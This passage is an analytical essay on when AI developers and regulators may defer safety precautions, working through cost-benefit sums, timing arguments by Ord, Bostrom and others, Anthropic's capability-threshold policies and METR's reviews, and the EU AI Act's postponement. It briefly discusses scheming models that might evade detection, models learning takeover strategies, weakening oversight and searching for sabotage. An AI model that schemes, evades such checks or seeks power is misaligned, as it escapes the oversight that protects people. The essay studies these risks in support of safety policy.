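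According to Reed, Irving accepts that AI companies' alignment plans might work, but points out that all the evidence for them comes from models that are still less capable than humans in important ways. Good behaviour in such models may be weak evidence of how their successors will behave. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, first written for colleagues at Anthropic, evhub (2025) calls most current models "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future ones.

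In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Reed mentioned an argument from Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind for expecting the good behaviour to last. The argument is that developers will mostly train models on tasks that last a week or perhaps a month, which is too short for taking over the world to be a useful strategy, so the models will not learn to attempt it. Irving called this "completely wrong". It does seem risky to rely on, since a model that learns to acquire money or influence for a month-long task might do the same on a longer one.

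Carlsmith is more hopeful, and would have AI take over experimental alignment research first. His essay appeared in 2025, so it is not a reply to Irving, but it suggests one, which is that people can use AI to look for the answers instead of waiting for them. Carlsmith notes that such research could also produce evidence of danger, which might persuade companies and governments to slow down before a disaster.

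The experiments by Chen and colleagues make this more plausible than when Carlsmith wrote, because they show agents can already do some research of this kind quickly and cheaply. But the evidence would still come from existing models, and a method that exposes a scheming model today might miss a cleverer one. Better experiments also help only as long as people can understand what the models are doing, and the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

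Carlsmith gives a good reason to think that people could learn a great deal before superintelligence arrives if they put in enough work. But Irving still seems right that they cannot count on learning enough by then. One can accept Irving's point without accepting the 50 per cent estimate or the call for a pause, and it is a problem for any plan that depends on having the answers by a certain date.

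### Which remedies to expect

The evidence supports some remedies much better than others, mainly according to whether anyone could tell that the remedy had worked.

| Remedy expected from AI | How people would know that it worked | Does the evidence support expecting it? |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining a model to remove a known fault | Tests for the fault, including some that the AI has not seen | Yes, if people control the model and have good tests |
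| Solving a precisely stated technical problem | A proof or a repeatable experiment | Yes, for some problems, though nobody can say which |
| Repairing a known weakness in software | The attack no longer works | Probably, since this is a checkable task |
| Finding dangerous faults that nobody has thought of | Often they would not know until the fault did damage | Not yet |
| Choosing which safety research matters most | Experts' opinions now, results years later | Not yet |
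| Certifying that a more capable AI is safe to trust | No agreed test exists | No |

The staff in the release case expect AI to "neutralise the misuse", which combines several of these remedies. AI may well become very good at repairing the software weaknesses that malicious users exploit. But somebody would also have to predict what those users will try next and judge whether the defences have missed anything. There is much less reason, on the evidence, to expect AI to do that reliably in six years.

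The strongest results apply only to what a developer can do before releasing a model, not to later defence, because the agents in Chen and colleagues' experiment improved models they could retrain.

It may also be cheap, since five agents working for 48 hours at $4 an hour would cost $960, apart from the processors needed for training. One problem the agents worked on was stopping models from helping with disguised harmful requests, which is part of what a safeguard would have to do. The developer's safeguard would also have to survive further training by people who wanted to remove it. Chen and colleagues did not test whether their improvements would last through extensive training on other tasks, but the developer could test this on its own model before publishing it.

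The staff compared the safeguard's price today with a forecast price for the defence, as if only the defence would become cheaper. If AI can also make the safeguard cheaper, the developer may save less by leaving it out than the staff suppose.

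## How much to do now and how much to leave for later

A company that expects better tools in future still has to decide which safety work to do this year. The philosopher Toby Ord offered a general way to decide in a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project. He asked when an hour of work does the most good in reducing *existential risks*, which threaten human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

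His main reason for waiting is *nearsightedness*, meaning that people see distant dangers poorly. Someone might spend ten years on one way of making AI safe, then learn that the danger lay elsewhere or that other researchers would have done the same work anyway. Someone who starts later has a better idea of what needs doing.

Ord also gives four reasons to start early:

- *Course setting.* If a large effort is heading in the wrong direction, turning it round sooner wastes less of it.
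- *Self-improvement.* Someone who learns a skill early can use it for longer.
- *Growth.* Early work can multiply. Ord thinks an hour spent recruiting people to a cause could well lead to a hundred hours of work later.
- *Serial depth.* People have to do some jobs in order, as builders finish one storey of a skyscraper before they start the next. Extra builders at the end cannot make up all the lost time.

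He concluded that for the next decade people should concentrate more on direction, skills and growth, and leave more of the research on particular risks until later. He thought such research might be worth less than a tenth as much in that decade as it would be nearer the danger. Commenters replied that early research teaches people things that planning cannot, and that a movement that saves its effort for later may break up before using it.

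Ord's advice depended on forecasts that are now out of date. In the survey he cited, the typical expert gave AI an even chance of reaching roughly human level by 2040, and a group of leading researchers put that date at 2050, so he thought most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) reports that users of the forecasting site Metaculus then expected artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI about as capable as people in most kinds of work) by 2041, and that Cotra had moved a similar forecast from 2050 to 2040.

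By March 2026, when Ord returned to the subject in *Broad Timelines*, the average Metaculus forecast had fallen over five years from about 50 years away to about 5. Ord gave an even chance that by 2038 AI would be able to take over the world if misaligned, and would be doubling the rate of scientific progress. He was very unsure, with an 80 per cent range of 3 to 100 years. METR later found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, which is a reason to move such estimates earlier.

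Nearsightedness is therefore a weaker reason to wait than it was in 2014, since researchers can already study systems that may resemble the dangerous ones. But slow projects can still be worthwhile. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have much effect and that transformative AI has a one-in-five chance of arriving first, so the book keeps 80 per cent of its expected value.

Nor can people wait until they know the date, because they are unlikely to know it in time to act on it. Ord compares a government that picks whichever forecast it likes to a mayor who is told that the local volcano has a 20 per cent chance of erupting next year and plans as though it will not.

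In the release case, nearsightedness gives the staff little reason to delay, because they know which model they are about to publish and their tests have shown how people could misuse it. It makes more sense to postpone work on defenses against attacks that nobody has devised yet, although the company could start training the people who will do that work.

### A sum for the release case

The staff could estimate whether the safeguard is worth its price. A simple version of the sum is:

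gain from the safeguard now = p × r × H × [1 − q(1 − s)] − C

- p is the chance that the harm arises if the developer leaves the safeguard out.
- r is the share of that chance that the safeguard removes.
- H is the size of the harm.
- q is the chance that the remedy works, given that the harm arises.
- s is the share of the harm that even a working remedy cannot undo, including any damage done before it arrives.
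- C is the cost of the safeguard.

The part in square brackets is the share of the harm that people can expect to suffer despite the remedy. It ranges from all of the harm, if the remedy never works, to none, if the remedy always works and can undo everything.

Suppose a harm has a 10 per cent chance of arising and would amount to £1,000 million, and a £5 million safeguard would reduce that chance by 30 per cent, to 7 per cent. Without any remedy, the safeguard would prevent £30 million of harm on average. If the remedy can undo all the harm, so that s is zero, the safeguard prevents an average of £30 million × (1 − q). This is less than the safeguard's cost, making deferral the better choice, only if the remedy's chance of working, q, is above five-sixths, or about 83 per cent.

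| Chance that the remedy works (q) | Share it cannot undo (s) | Average harm the safeguard prevents | Gain after paying for the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any | £30 million | £25 million |
| 0.5 | 0 | £15 million | £10 million |
| 0.9 | 0 | £3 million | −£2 million |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | £8.4 million | £3.4 million |
| 1 | 0.2 | £6 million | £1 million |
| Any | 1 | £30 million | £25 million |

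By this calculation, the company should save its money if there is a 90 per cent chance of a complete remedy. But if a fifth of the harm is irreversible, the safeguard is worth buying at the same 90 per cent. Once the irreversible share exceeds a sixth, the safeguard is worth its price even if the remedy is certain to work. The staff already expect some misuse in the first six years, and no later remedy could reverse any deaths it caused. They may therefore learn more by estimating s than by arguing about whether q is 0.9 or 0.95.

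They could also easily use the wrong value for q by counting futures in which the harm never arises. Suppose they imagine 100 possible futures. The harm arises in ten of them and the remedy works in 90, but only five of those 90 are futures with the harm. Then q is 0.5, not 0.9, and the safeguard is worth three times its cost.

A remedy could easily fail in this way. For example, if attackers get unusually good AI, the misuse will be worse and the defences will be more likely to fail. What AI has done for safety so far doesn't support any precise value for q, so the staff should check whether their answer holds across a range of values.

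The sum also leaves out the cost of the remedy. Suppose people must spend £100 million to repair the harm whenever it arises. The safeguard lowers the chance of the harm by three percentage points, so it saves them another £3 million on average. When q is 0.9 and s is zero, this raises the safeguard's benefit from £3 million to £6 million, which is more than the safeguard costs.

Companies can also defer part of a precaution. Suppose the developer could achieve two-thirds of the safeguard's effect by spending £1 million to remove the most dangerous material from the model's training data, and the remaining third by spending the other £4 million. With q at 0.9 and s at 0.2, the cheap part prevents £5.6 million of harm and the expensive part £2.8 million. Together they prevent more harm than they cost, but the expensive part alone does not. If this calculation were all that mattered, the developer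 should do the cheap part now and could leave the rest to the remedy.

### Why a duty may not follow the sum

When q is 0.9 and s is zero, omitting the safeguard leaves society £2 million better off, because the developer saves £5 million while other people bear £3 million of expected harm. That net gain does not by itself entitle the developer to shift the risk onto them, just as nobody may break a neighbour's £300 window merely because it would save them £500.

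One might allow for this by giving harm to other people more weight. If every pound they lose counts three times as much as a pound the developer saves, the remedy needs more than about a 94 per cent chance of working, instead of 83 per cent. But weighting their losses doesn't account for whether they agreed to the risk. Contractualists would also object to adding up different people's losses, and would instead compare individual complaints, either before the event or after it.

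A charity that did not help create the danger can rely more on the cost-benefit calculation. If it could prevent more harm by spending the £5 million on malaria, it probably should. The developer needs a better justification for leaving out the safeguard, such as an arrangement that those at risk would have good reason to accept. If the calculation also supports the safeguard, the staff cannot even claim that leaving it out would save money overall.

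### What precaution costs people alive now

Delay can cost money, and it can also lead to deaths from diseases that better AI could have cured. Bostrom (2026) makes this argument about superintelligence in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. About 170,000 people die every day, and a well-aligned superintelligence might prevent most of those deaths. Bostrom therefore compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition rather than to Russian roulette.

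He considers only people who are already alive, and begins by comparing an immediate launch with never launching at all. Suppose the average person has 40 years left. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, they could expect about 1,400 more years. If launching it has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it increases their life expectancy when:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

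This is true whenever x is below about 97 per cent. If better medicine added only 20 years, the limit would fall to 33 per cent.

Bostrom gets the 97 per cent figure by assuming that people can never launch later, when it would be safer. In a second model, he supposes that safety research lowers the danger each year and asks how long people should wait.

| Yearly fall in the danger | Best wait if it starts at 20 per cent | Best wait if it starts at 50 per cent |
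|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | None | None |
| 10 per cent | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50 per cent | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 99 per cent | 9.5 months | About a year |

These falls are relative, so a 10 per cent fall takes a danger of 20 per cent to 18 per cent. The waits in the table are longest when safety research moves at an intermediate speed, because waiting gains too little to be worthwhile when research is very slow, and people do not have to wait long when it is very fast.

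On these assumptions, if the danger falls by 10 per cent a year, people would launch in both cases once the chance of the launch killing everyone had dropped to just under 19 per cent. At that point, the average person who waited another year would have about a one-in-40 chance of dying before the launch, and the year's research would raise the chance of surviving it by roughly the same proportion.

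The results change if people care less about years in the distant future. If the danger starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth a year, a 3 per cent yearly discount lengthens the best wait from 8 months to 2.6 years. If life after superintelligence would also be twice as good as life now, it is best to launch at once.

Bostrom thinks safety research will be most productive once an AGI exists for researchers to examine. In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away, and the danger falls by 10 per cent a year until then. Once AGI exists, the danger falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for about four months, then at 25 per cent for a year, and more slowly after that. He concludes that people should then pause for 3.6 months if the danger was 20 per cent at the start, and for 1.3 years if it was 50 per cent. In many of his scenarios, he finds that people should also try to reach AGI sooner,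 a strategy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

This supports leaving some safety research until later, but only if people finish it before the launch, and the staff in the release case want to release first. Bostrom also considers periodic safety tests and finds that people do better with a plan that responds to the results than with a fixed launch date. They can launch early if a system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. A developer that has already published its weights cannot respond to a later failure by delaying the release.

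In most of Bostrom's models, the danger from AI comes at the launch. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), it begins much earlier, because risk also builds up while a company runs a dangerous AI model and each time the company trains a stronger one. Later research may be more productive, but a late pause cannot protect people from risks they have already faced.

Gan considers a company that would take 18 months to develop its models at full speed, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Regulators cap the risk in any month at about 1 per cent and allow a year's delay. The company can meet both limits by first putting all its computers into safety research and then developing its models at the normal pace. Its computing power quadruples in a year, so if it starts a year late, an eighth of its computers can do the work that would have taken half of them before, and it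 can use the rest for more safety research.

The total chance of catastrophe then falls to 8 per cent, even if safety research is much less productive than Gan mainly assumes. Customers lose 13 per cent of the value they would have received over five years, including all the value from the first two years. These figures rest on the judgements of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, because nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger. They still illustrate how doing the safety work first can sacrifice less value than it seems to, if the company's resources are growing quickly.

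In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom also lists ways a pause could go wrong. It might come too early and make people reluctant to pause again, push development into secret military programmes, or let computing power accumulate until there is a sudden and more dangerous jump in AI capability. He adds that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

### Whose gamble it is

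In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations, pays too little attention to what people want and says nothing about consent. Most people care about things besides how long they live, such as whether humanity carries on. He thinks someone asked to accept a 1 per cent chance that AI kills everyone in 2030, in return for a good chance of reaching the age of 1,000, would probably find the question absurd. He wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence.

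The surgery comparison is weakest on consent. A patient with heart disease decides for herself whether to have the operation, and she benefits if it succeeds. Launching superintelligence would impose the risk on everybody, including people who had refused it. In that respect it is closer to Shue's gambler, who points the revolver at a sleeping person, although the people put at risk by superintelligence might also benefit from it.

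People also differ in how much they have to lose. Bostrom notes that the old and the sick would gain most from an early launch, and argues that giving priority to the worse off therefore favours speed. An early launch might be a reasonable gamble for a 90-year-old with a failing heart, but a healthy child could lose 80 years of life. The child could wait for better odds, so the patient's urgency doesn't seem to justify imposing the gamble on the child.

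A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* expected people to quote the calculation in support of acceleration even though it sets aside almost every moral and practical problem. The reply was that an incomplete view can still be part of a better one. That seems fair, as long as nobody treats the calculation as a complete answer. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* considers the gamble for humanity and suggests that a risk of a few per cent could be worth taking. That is much less than 19 per cent, although any such figure is very speculative.

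Bostrom is right that delay can have victims, and a developer should count them. Suppose the safeguard would delay a release, depriving the public of benefits worth £20 million. The safeguard's full cost would then be £25 million instead of £5 million, and if the remedy could undo everything, deferring the safeguard would have the lower expected cost once q passed about 0.17. Deferral would also benefit other people, so the developer would no longer be endangering people only to save itself money. But it should count only benefits that people would lose because of the delay. For example, doctors who can already use the model on the company's computers do not have to wait for the company to publish the weights.

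### Whether the danger will pass

Future generations may seem to make the case for precaution overwhelming, because so many people will never live if humanity dies out. The philosopher David Thorstad disputes this in *High risk, low reward*. Suppose that every century of human life has the same value, and that humanity faces the same risk of extinction in each. Humanity's future is then worth:

value of a century × (1 − risk) ÷ risk

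The future is worth only four centuries if the risk is 20 per cent a century, but 999 centuries if the risk is 0.1 per cent.

Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth a tenth of a century, however high the risk is. Cutting it from 20 to 18 per cent adds two percentage points to the chance of reaching a future worth five centuries, including the present one. Cutting it from 2 to 1.8 per cent adds only 0.2 points, but the future it protects is worth 50 centuries, so the gain is also 0.1 centuries. A more dangerous world has less future to protect, so greater danger does not make the same proportional cut more important, although people who think the world is very dangerous usually conclude that it does.

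They can avoid this result if they believe humanity is living through a *time of perils*, in which the risk is high now but will soon become very low. Suppose someone has a 20 per cent chance of dying on each day of a weekend, but will probably live a long life if she survives. She should go to great lengths to reduce that risk. If she instead faces the same risk every day for a year, she will almost certainly die whatever she does today.

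The value of reducing risk this century depends on how long the dangerous period lasts. Suppose the risk is 20 per cent a century for two centuries and then falls to 0.1 per cent. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth, to 18 per cent, is worth about 16 centuries. If the dangerous period lasts 50 centuries instead, the same cut is worth only about a tenth of a century.

Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far or so soon. Carl Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, but Thorstad thinks they give little detail on how wisdom could lower the risk enough. Others expect richer societies to spend more on safety. But new technology creates many of the dangers, and safety technology can be dangerous too. For example, people who learn to push asteroids away from the Earth might also learn to push them towards it.

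He sets aside the possibility that AI will end the dangerous period. But someone who expects future AI to deal with humanity's main dangers has to believe something very close to that. If they are right, humanity could have a very long and safe future once such AI arrives, which makes it far more important to survive until then.

The forecast therefore weakens the case for some precautions and strengthens it for others. If misuse of a model would damage software that later AI could probably repair, there is reason to spend less on preventing it. If misuse could cause human extinction, s is 1 and q drops out of the sum, since no remedy can help after everyone is dead. The prospect of a good future then only makes H larger.

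Even if the forecast is wrong, precaution can still be important under Thorstad's argument. He disputes the claim that reducing existential risk has *astronomical* value. Cutting a 20 per cent chance of extinction to 18 per cent would still save, on average, 160 million of the roughly eight billion people alive today, if the disaster would have come in their lifetimes.

### Whether a safeguard can make a later failure worse

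Some philosophers have considered whether precautions could do harm even if they cost nothing. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Safety*, imagine a climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but will not prevent the fall. Someone who cares about her should refuse, because she would break a few bones by falling now and might die by falling later. They make a parallel argument about AI:

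1. A serious AI failure is certain to happen.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we expect the result to be.
3. If we take safety measures, we should expect AI to be more powerful when it first fails.
4. We should not do things that we expect to make matters worse.

It follows that people should not take the safety measures. Cappelen and his co-authors present this as a puzzle in which apparently sound reasoning leads to a highly implausible conclusion, and they consider several ways to resolve it.

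An optimist can deny the first premise and hope that safety will improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues reply that fallible people have to carry out any safety measure, and that each further step towards perfect safety is harder than the last. Even if safety and danger stayed evenly matched on average, danger would sometimes get ahead.

These are good reasons to expect some failures, but the first premise holds only if failure is certain. By a failure they mean an event that directly causes at least 10,000 deaths. A measure that may prevent such an event altogether might be worth taking even if it would make any failure that still happened somewhat worse. The safeguard in the calculation lowers the chance of harm from 10 to 7 per cent. If it also made the harm a fifth larger, the average harm would still fall from £100 million to £84 million. The harm would have to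 grow by more than 43 per cent before the safeguard raised the average.

It can also be a mistake to look only at the first failure. Cappelen and colleagues describe a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and then a city of 400,000. You can save only the village. If you do, the first attack will be the larger one on the town, but you should obviously still save the village. Cappelen and colleagues agree, but they point out that an early AI disaster might prompt people to prevent a later one.

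That is possible, and the staff might even argue that some early misuse of their model would be a useful warning, but the people it harmed would not have agreed to be harmed for that purpose. The company could also warn everyone without harming anybody by publishing its test results.

Another answer is to limit the damage after a failure. Cappelen and colleagues think this is even harder than prevention. Smoothing out the ripples from a rock thrown into a pond would take extraordinary precision, though anyone can throw the rock, and no technology can bring back the dead. If they are right, their argument counts against deferral at least as much as against precaution, because the staff are relying on later AI to limit the damage.

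The argument also depends on the safety measure. A commenter on Cappelen and colleagues objected that many people who worry about AI mainly want developers to pause or stop, which would be more like asking the climber to come down. The developer's safeguard is not much like chalk either, because it makes one model harder to misuse without making it more capable.

It could still have a similar effect if the developer felt reassured and released a more dangerous model sooner. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* also warns that better safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk, because selfish developers may be willing to take larger gambles. Leaving this model unprotected would not make the next one safer, so the developer should instead hold the next one to at least as strict a standard.

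## What must be in place before a precaution is postponed

Suppose a town puts off building a flood barrier this year because better machines will soon make it cheaper. The town will be able to build the barrier later, but that doesn't mean it will, just as Professor Procrastinate was able to write her review but would not have written it. Nobody in the town has yet promised to build anything. What would the council have to arrange now for residents to rely on the barrier being built later?

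A council that postpones a flood barrier has to know when to start building, so it might choose a river level at which work must begin. Somebody has to read the gauge and be obliged to give the order, or each department may wait for another. The council also has to reserve money for the barrier and keep houses off the riverbank where it would be built.

The same things matter for any precaution that people put off. Deferral is defensible only if:

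1. there is an observable trigger for acting,
2. a named party is bound to act on it,
3. that party has set aside the resources to act, and
4. the option to act stays open until then.

The trigger fails if nobody can tell whether it has happened, as with a promise to act "when the risk becomes serious". It also fails if it comes too late, as it would if a council that needs two years to build a flood barrier waited until the streets flooded. If a company defines its trigger by what AI can do, faster progress can leave it with too little time to act. Suppose a safeguard takes a year to build, and the company sets its trigger at a level it expects its models to reach a year before they become dangerous. If progress then becomes twice as fast, as METR estimates it has at Anthropic, the company will have only six months.

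The second condition fails if the promise is only that "society" will respond, or if whoever made it can cancel it when keeping it becomes expensive. The third fails if a company has a clear trigger and a conscientious safety officer, but all its engineers are busy with the next product. Resources include people who still know how to do the work, which is one reason for the duty to keep an ability.

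The option to act can disappear in a single step, as when a developer publishes a model's weights. It can also fade as people come to depend on a model. If every hospital relies on one, its maker may no longer be able to switch it off without hurting patients.

The arrangements for taking a postponed precaution later should be firmer the worse the harm would be and the harder it would be to reverse. A homeowner who puts off painting a fence, for example, does not need a trust fund or a legal deadline. Even when the arrangements are very firm, people exposed to the danger in the meantime may still have a complaint.

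### How capability thresholds work

Several AI companies have promised to strengthen safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of ability, called a *capability threshold*. Anthropic published the first policy of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within months.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) shows how such a promise works. One of its thresholds is the ability to significantly help people with an undergraduate science degree or similar training make and use weapons such as biological ones. Once a model passes this threshold, Anthropic must protect it against persistent attempts at misuse and against theft by criminals, terrorists and similar groups.

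Anthropic's policy required full tests whenever a model was notably more capable than the last one tested, or after six months of improvements. The company had to treat a model as having passed the threshold unless it could show otherwise. If the safeguards were not ready, it could use temporary measures that gave the same assurance. If it could not do that, it had to withdraw the model from customers or delete its weights, depending on which protection was missing. It also had to stop training models that were at least as capable until it had secured them against theft.

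This deferral met the four conditions fairly well. Uncertainty counted as a trigger, so Anthropic could not put off acting merely because its tests were inconclusive. The policy named the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" as the people who had to decide, and expected about 5 to 10 per cent of employees to work on security. The company also kept the weights on its own computers, so it could still withdraw a model.

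The second condition was the weakest. In a footnote, Anthropic said it might lower the required safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent ones, because Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. The policy also didn't specify the safeguards for some later thresholds. Anthropic had promised to define them before reaching those thresholds and to apply them once it did.

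Anthropic kept the promise at least once, in May 2025, when it switched on the stronger safeguards against weapons misuse, including software that blocks dangerous questions and answers.

### How Anthropic rewrote its policy

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this policy with a very different one. Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons.

The developer found the thresholds much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but by the time such studies finished, more powerful models were available.

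Governments had also moved slowly, though Anthropic had hoped that evidence of a model crossing a threshold would persuade them and other companies to act together. Finally, some of the later safeguards might be impossible for one company to provide. Anthropic cited a RAND report that called security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The policy says that Anthropic "cannot commit" to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own. Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as public goals rather than hard commitments, and a report on the risks of its models every three to six months.

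Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can argue the same about its own model, Anthropic will wait until its safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

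Neither promise covers a close race against a careless rival. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" a pause in other cases, but it is not bound to pause. It argues that if one developer stops while others continue, the least careful will set the pace and the careful one will lose its influence. That may be true and may even justify continuing, but the exception makes the promises much less reliable for people who depend on them, like a council's promise to build a flood barrier unless the towns upstream refuse to build theirs.

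Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July, increasing scrutiny in some ways and reducing it in others. In April it allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that advises on changes to the policy, to demand external reviews of its risk reports. In July it lowered the requirement for sharing unredacted reports internally from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees.

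The changes to the threshold for AI-accelerated progress show how hard a trigger can be to define.

| Version | When Anthropic would count progress as dramatically accelerated |
|---|---|
| 2.2 (May 2025) | One year of observed or projected progress equals two years at the average rate of 2018 to 2024 |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | Two years of progress at the 2018 to 2024 rate fit into one, though readers could take this to mean that researchers are twice as productive |
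| 3.1 (April 2026) | AI's overall abilities improve twice as fast, whatever happens to researchers' productivity |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | The company observes or expects a doubling, automation is plausibly a substantial cause, and progress seems likely to speed up further |

Suppose AI doubles a company's rate of progress, but that rate would otherwise have halved because other improvements have become harder to find. Overall progress stays the same, so under the July wording Anthropic would not count the threshold as met. Anthropic says the threshold is meant to detect a runaway process in which AI keeps speeding up its own development, and the wording makes sense for that purpose. But the company could be relying heavily on AI to do its research whether or not overall progress speeds up, and it would have to check that work.

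The burden of proof also seems to have shifted. The 2025 policy required Anthropic to show that a model had *not* reached a threshold. Under version 3.4, the threshold for automated research is met if the company determines that it is.

### Whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold

By early 2026 Anthropic could hardly tell how close it was to the policy's higher threshold. In February it admitted on the policy's web page that it was increasingly difficult to rule out even a lower threshold, the ability to do an entry-level researcher's job, and that doing so was more subjective than it would like.

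The first version of METR's review of Anthropic's February risk report found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic's models did so well on the available tests that the scores were no longer very informative, and the conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) pointed to research showing that people's answers to similar surveys are not very reliable. It also objected that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

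In its public risk report of August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not doubled the pace. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes a private version that was less definite. Its central estimate was a speedup of just under two times, which Anthropic thought more likely to be too high than too low, though it still considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from one of the company's indicators that research had sped up 1.97 times, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

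In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR judged that the August report had understated the acceleration of AI R&D. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Cotra, who also thought that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it.

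In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

Counting an expected doubling is sensible, because a trigger should give some warning. But outsiders can check an expectation only if they can see the evidence for it, and METR could not publish most of the evidence it found most informative. The difference between 1.97 and 2 also makes almost no difference to safety, but the policy's threshold of 2 gives a company a reason to argue about which side it is on.

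Now that the line has been crossed, version 3.4 requires Anthropic to have outside experts review any risk report that it has heavily redacted. The company also plans measures such as keeping comprehensive records of its AI development and searching them for signs of sabotage. But it has to delay its models only if one of the two conditions about competitors also holds.

### The EU's postponement

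The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires the makers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants or decide who receives benefits, to manage the systems' risks, keep records and let people oversee what the systems do. Most of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026.

An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus took effect on 27 July, six days before that deadline. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amendment moved the duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

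This deferral relies on better preparation rather than better AI. The European Commission argued that the technical standards for showing compliance were late and that some governments had not yet chosen enforcement authorities. Companies might therefore have spent a lot of money guessing what the law required, then had to redo the work once the standards appeared. The Commission also wanted to reduce costs for European businesses competing with foreign ones.

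Critics replied that the people affected would go without protection in the meantime. The EU's data protection bodies expressed concern about the delay because AI was changing quickly. The delay may also penalise companies that prepared on time, since they have paid for work their competitors can now put off.

A calendar date is a good trigger in that nobody can dispute whether it has arrived, but it does not change with the level of danger. If AI improves twice as fast as the legislators expected, the duties will still begin in December 2027. The Commission had first proposed that the duties begin sooner if the standards were ready, and no later than the new dates, but the legislators chose fixed dates.

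The law meets the second condition better than a company's policy does, because authorities can fine a company that breaks the law. But legislators have just postponed the duties and can do so again. They may be tempted to if governments do not use the extra time to finish the standards and hire inspectors, since the same reason for delay will then apply in 2027.

Delay also limits the option to act later. The AI Act mostly exempts high-risk systems that were already on the market when its duties began, unless their makers later change the design significantly. A longer delay therefore exempts more systems, some of them permanently. Governments could have avoided this by requiring systems sold during the delay to comply once it ended.

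### The case for conditional promises

A company can save a good deal of money by promising to act at a threshold instead of acting now. If a safeguard would cost £10 million and there is a 40 per cent chance that anyone will need it, a company that waits for a reliable trigger spends £4 million on average, rather than the £10 million it would spend by building now.

The company can also learn more before it acts. When Anthropic wrote its first policy in 2023, its models did little but chat. Two and a half years later they could browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks. Detailed safeguards designed in 2023 for these later systems might well have protected against the wrong risks.

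Conditional promises can also make a company work faster on safeguards. Anthropic says its policy required safeguards before new models could launch, which encouraged employees to develop better ways to block dangerous requests. It also thinks such policies helped inform laws in California, New York and the EU that require companies to publish how they manage catastrophic risks.

### The case against them

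These advantages depend on the company noticing the trigger and keeping its promise. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that it will not. The promise then costs £3.2 million on average instead of £10 million, a saving of £6.8 million, but there is an 8 per cent chance that people will need the safeguard and not have it. If the safeguard would have prevented the whole harm, waiting is cheaper only when that harm is below £85 million. For a disaster that could kill thousands of people, the promise would need to be far more reliable.

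Companies sometimes miss deadlines and leave gaps in their tests. In 2024 Anthropic reported that it had completed a set of tests three days after the three-month deadline in its policy, and that some of the tests had lacked basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model. It then extended the interval to six months because, it said, rushing made the tests worse. Three days hardly matter and the reason is fair, but the change meant the company had to test only half as often.

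A company can also respond to a trigger and then fail to keep the safeguard working. The blog commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes an eleven-month gap in the software that screens for help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier, but it disclosed it and revised its past assessment of the risk. A conditional promise therefore has to include checking that the safeguard still works.

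Competition can also loosen the terms. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects AI companies to change a threshold whenever a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. Sometimes they may be right to, because the threshold may have been a poor measure of danger. But the company making that judgment would also have to pay for the safeguard, which gives it a financial reason to change the threshold.

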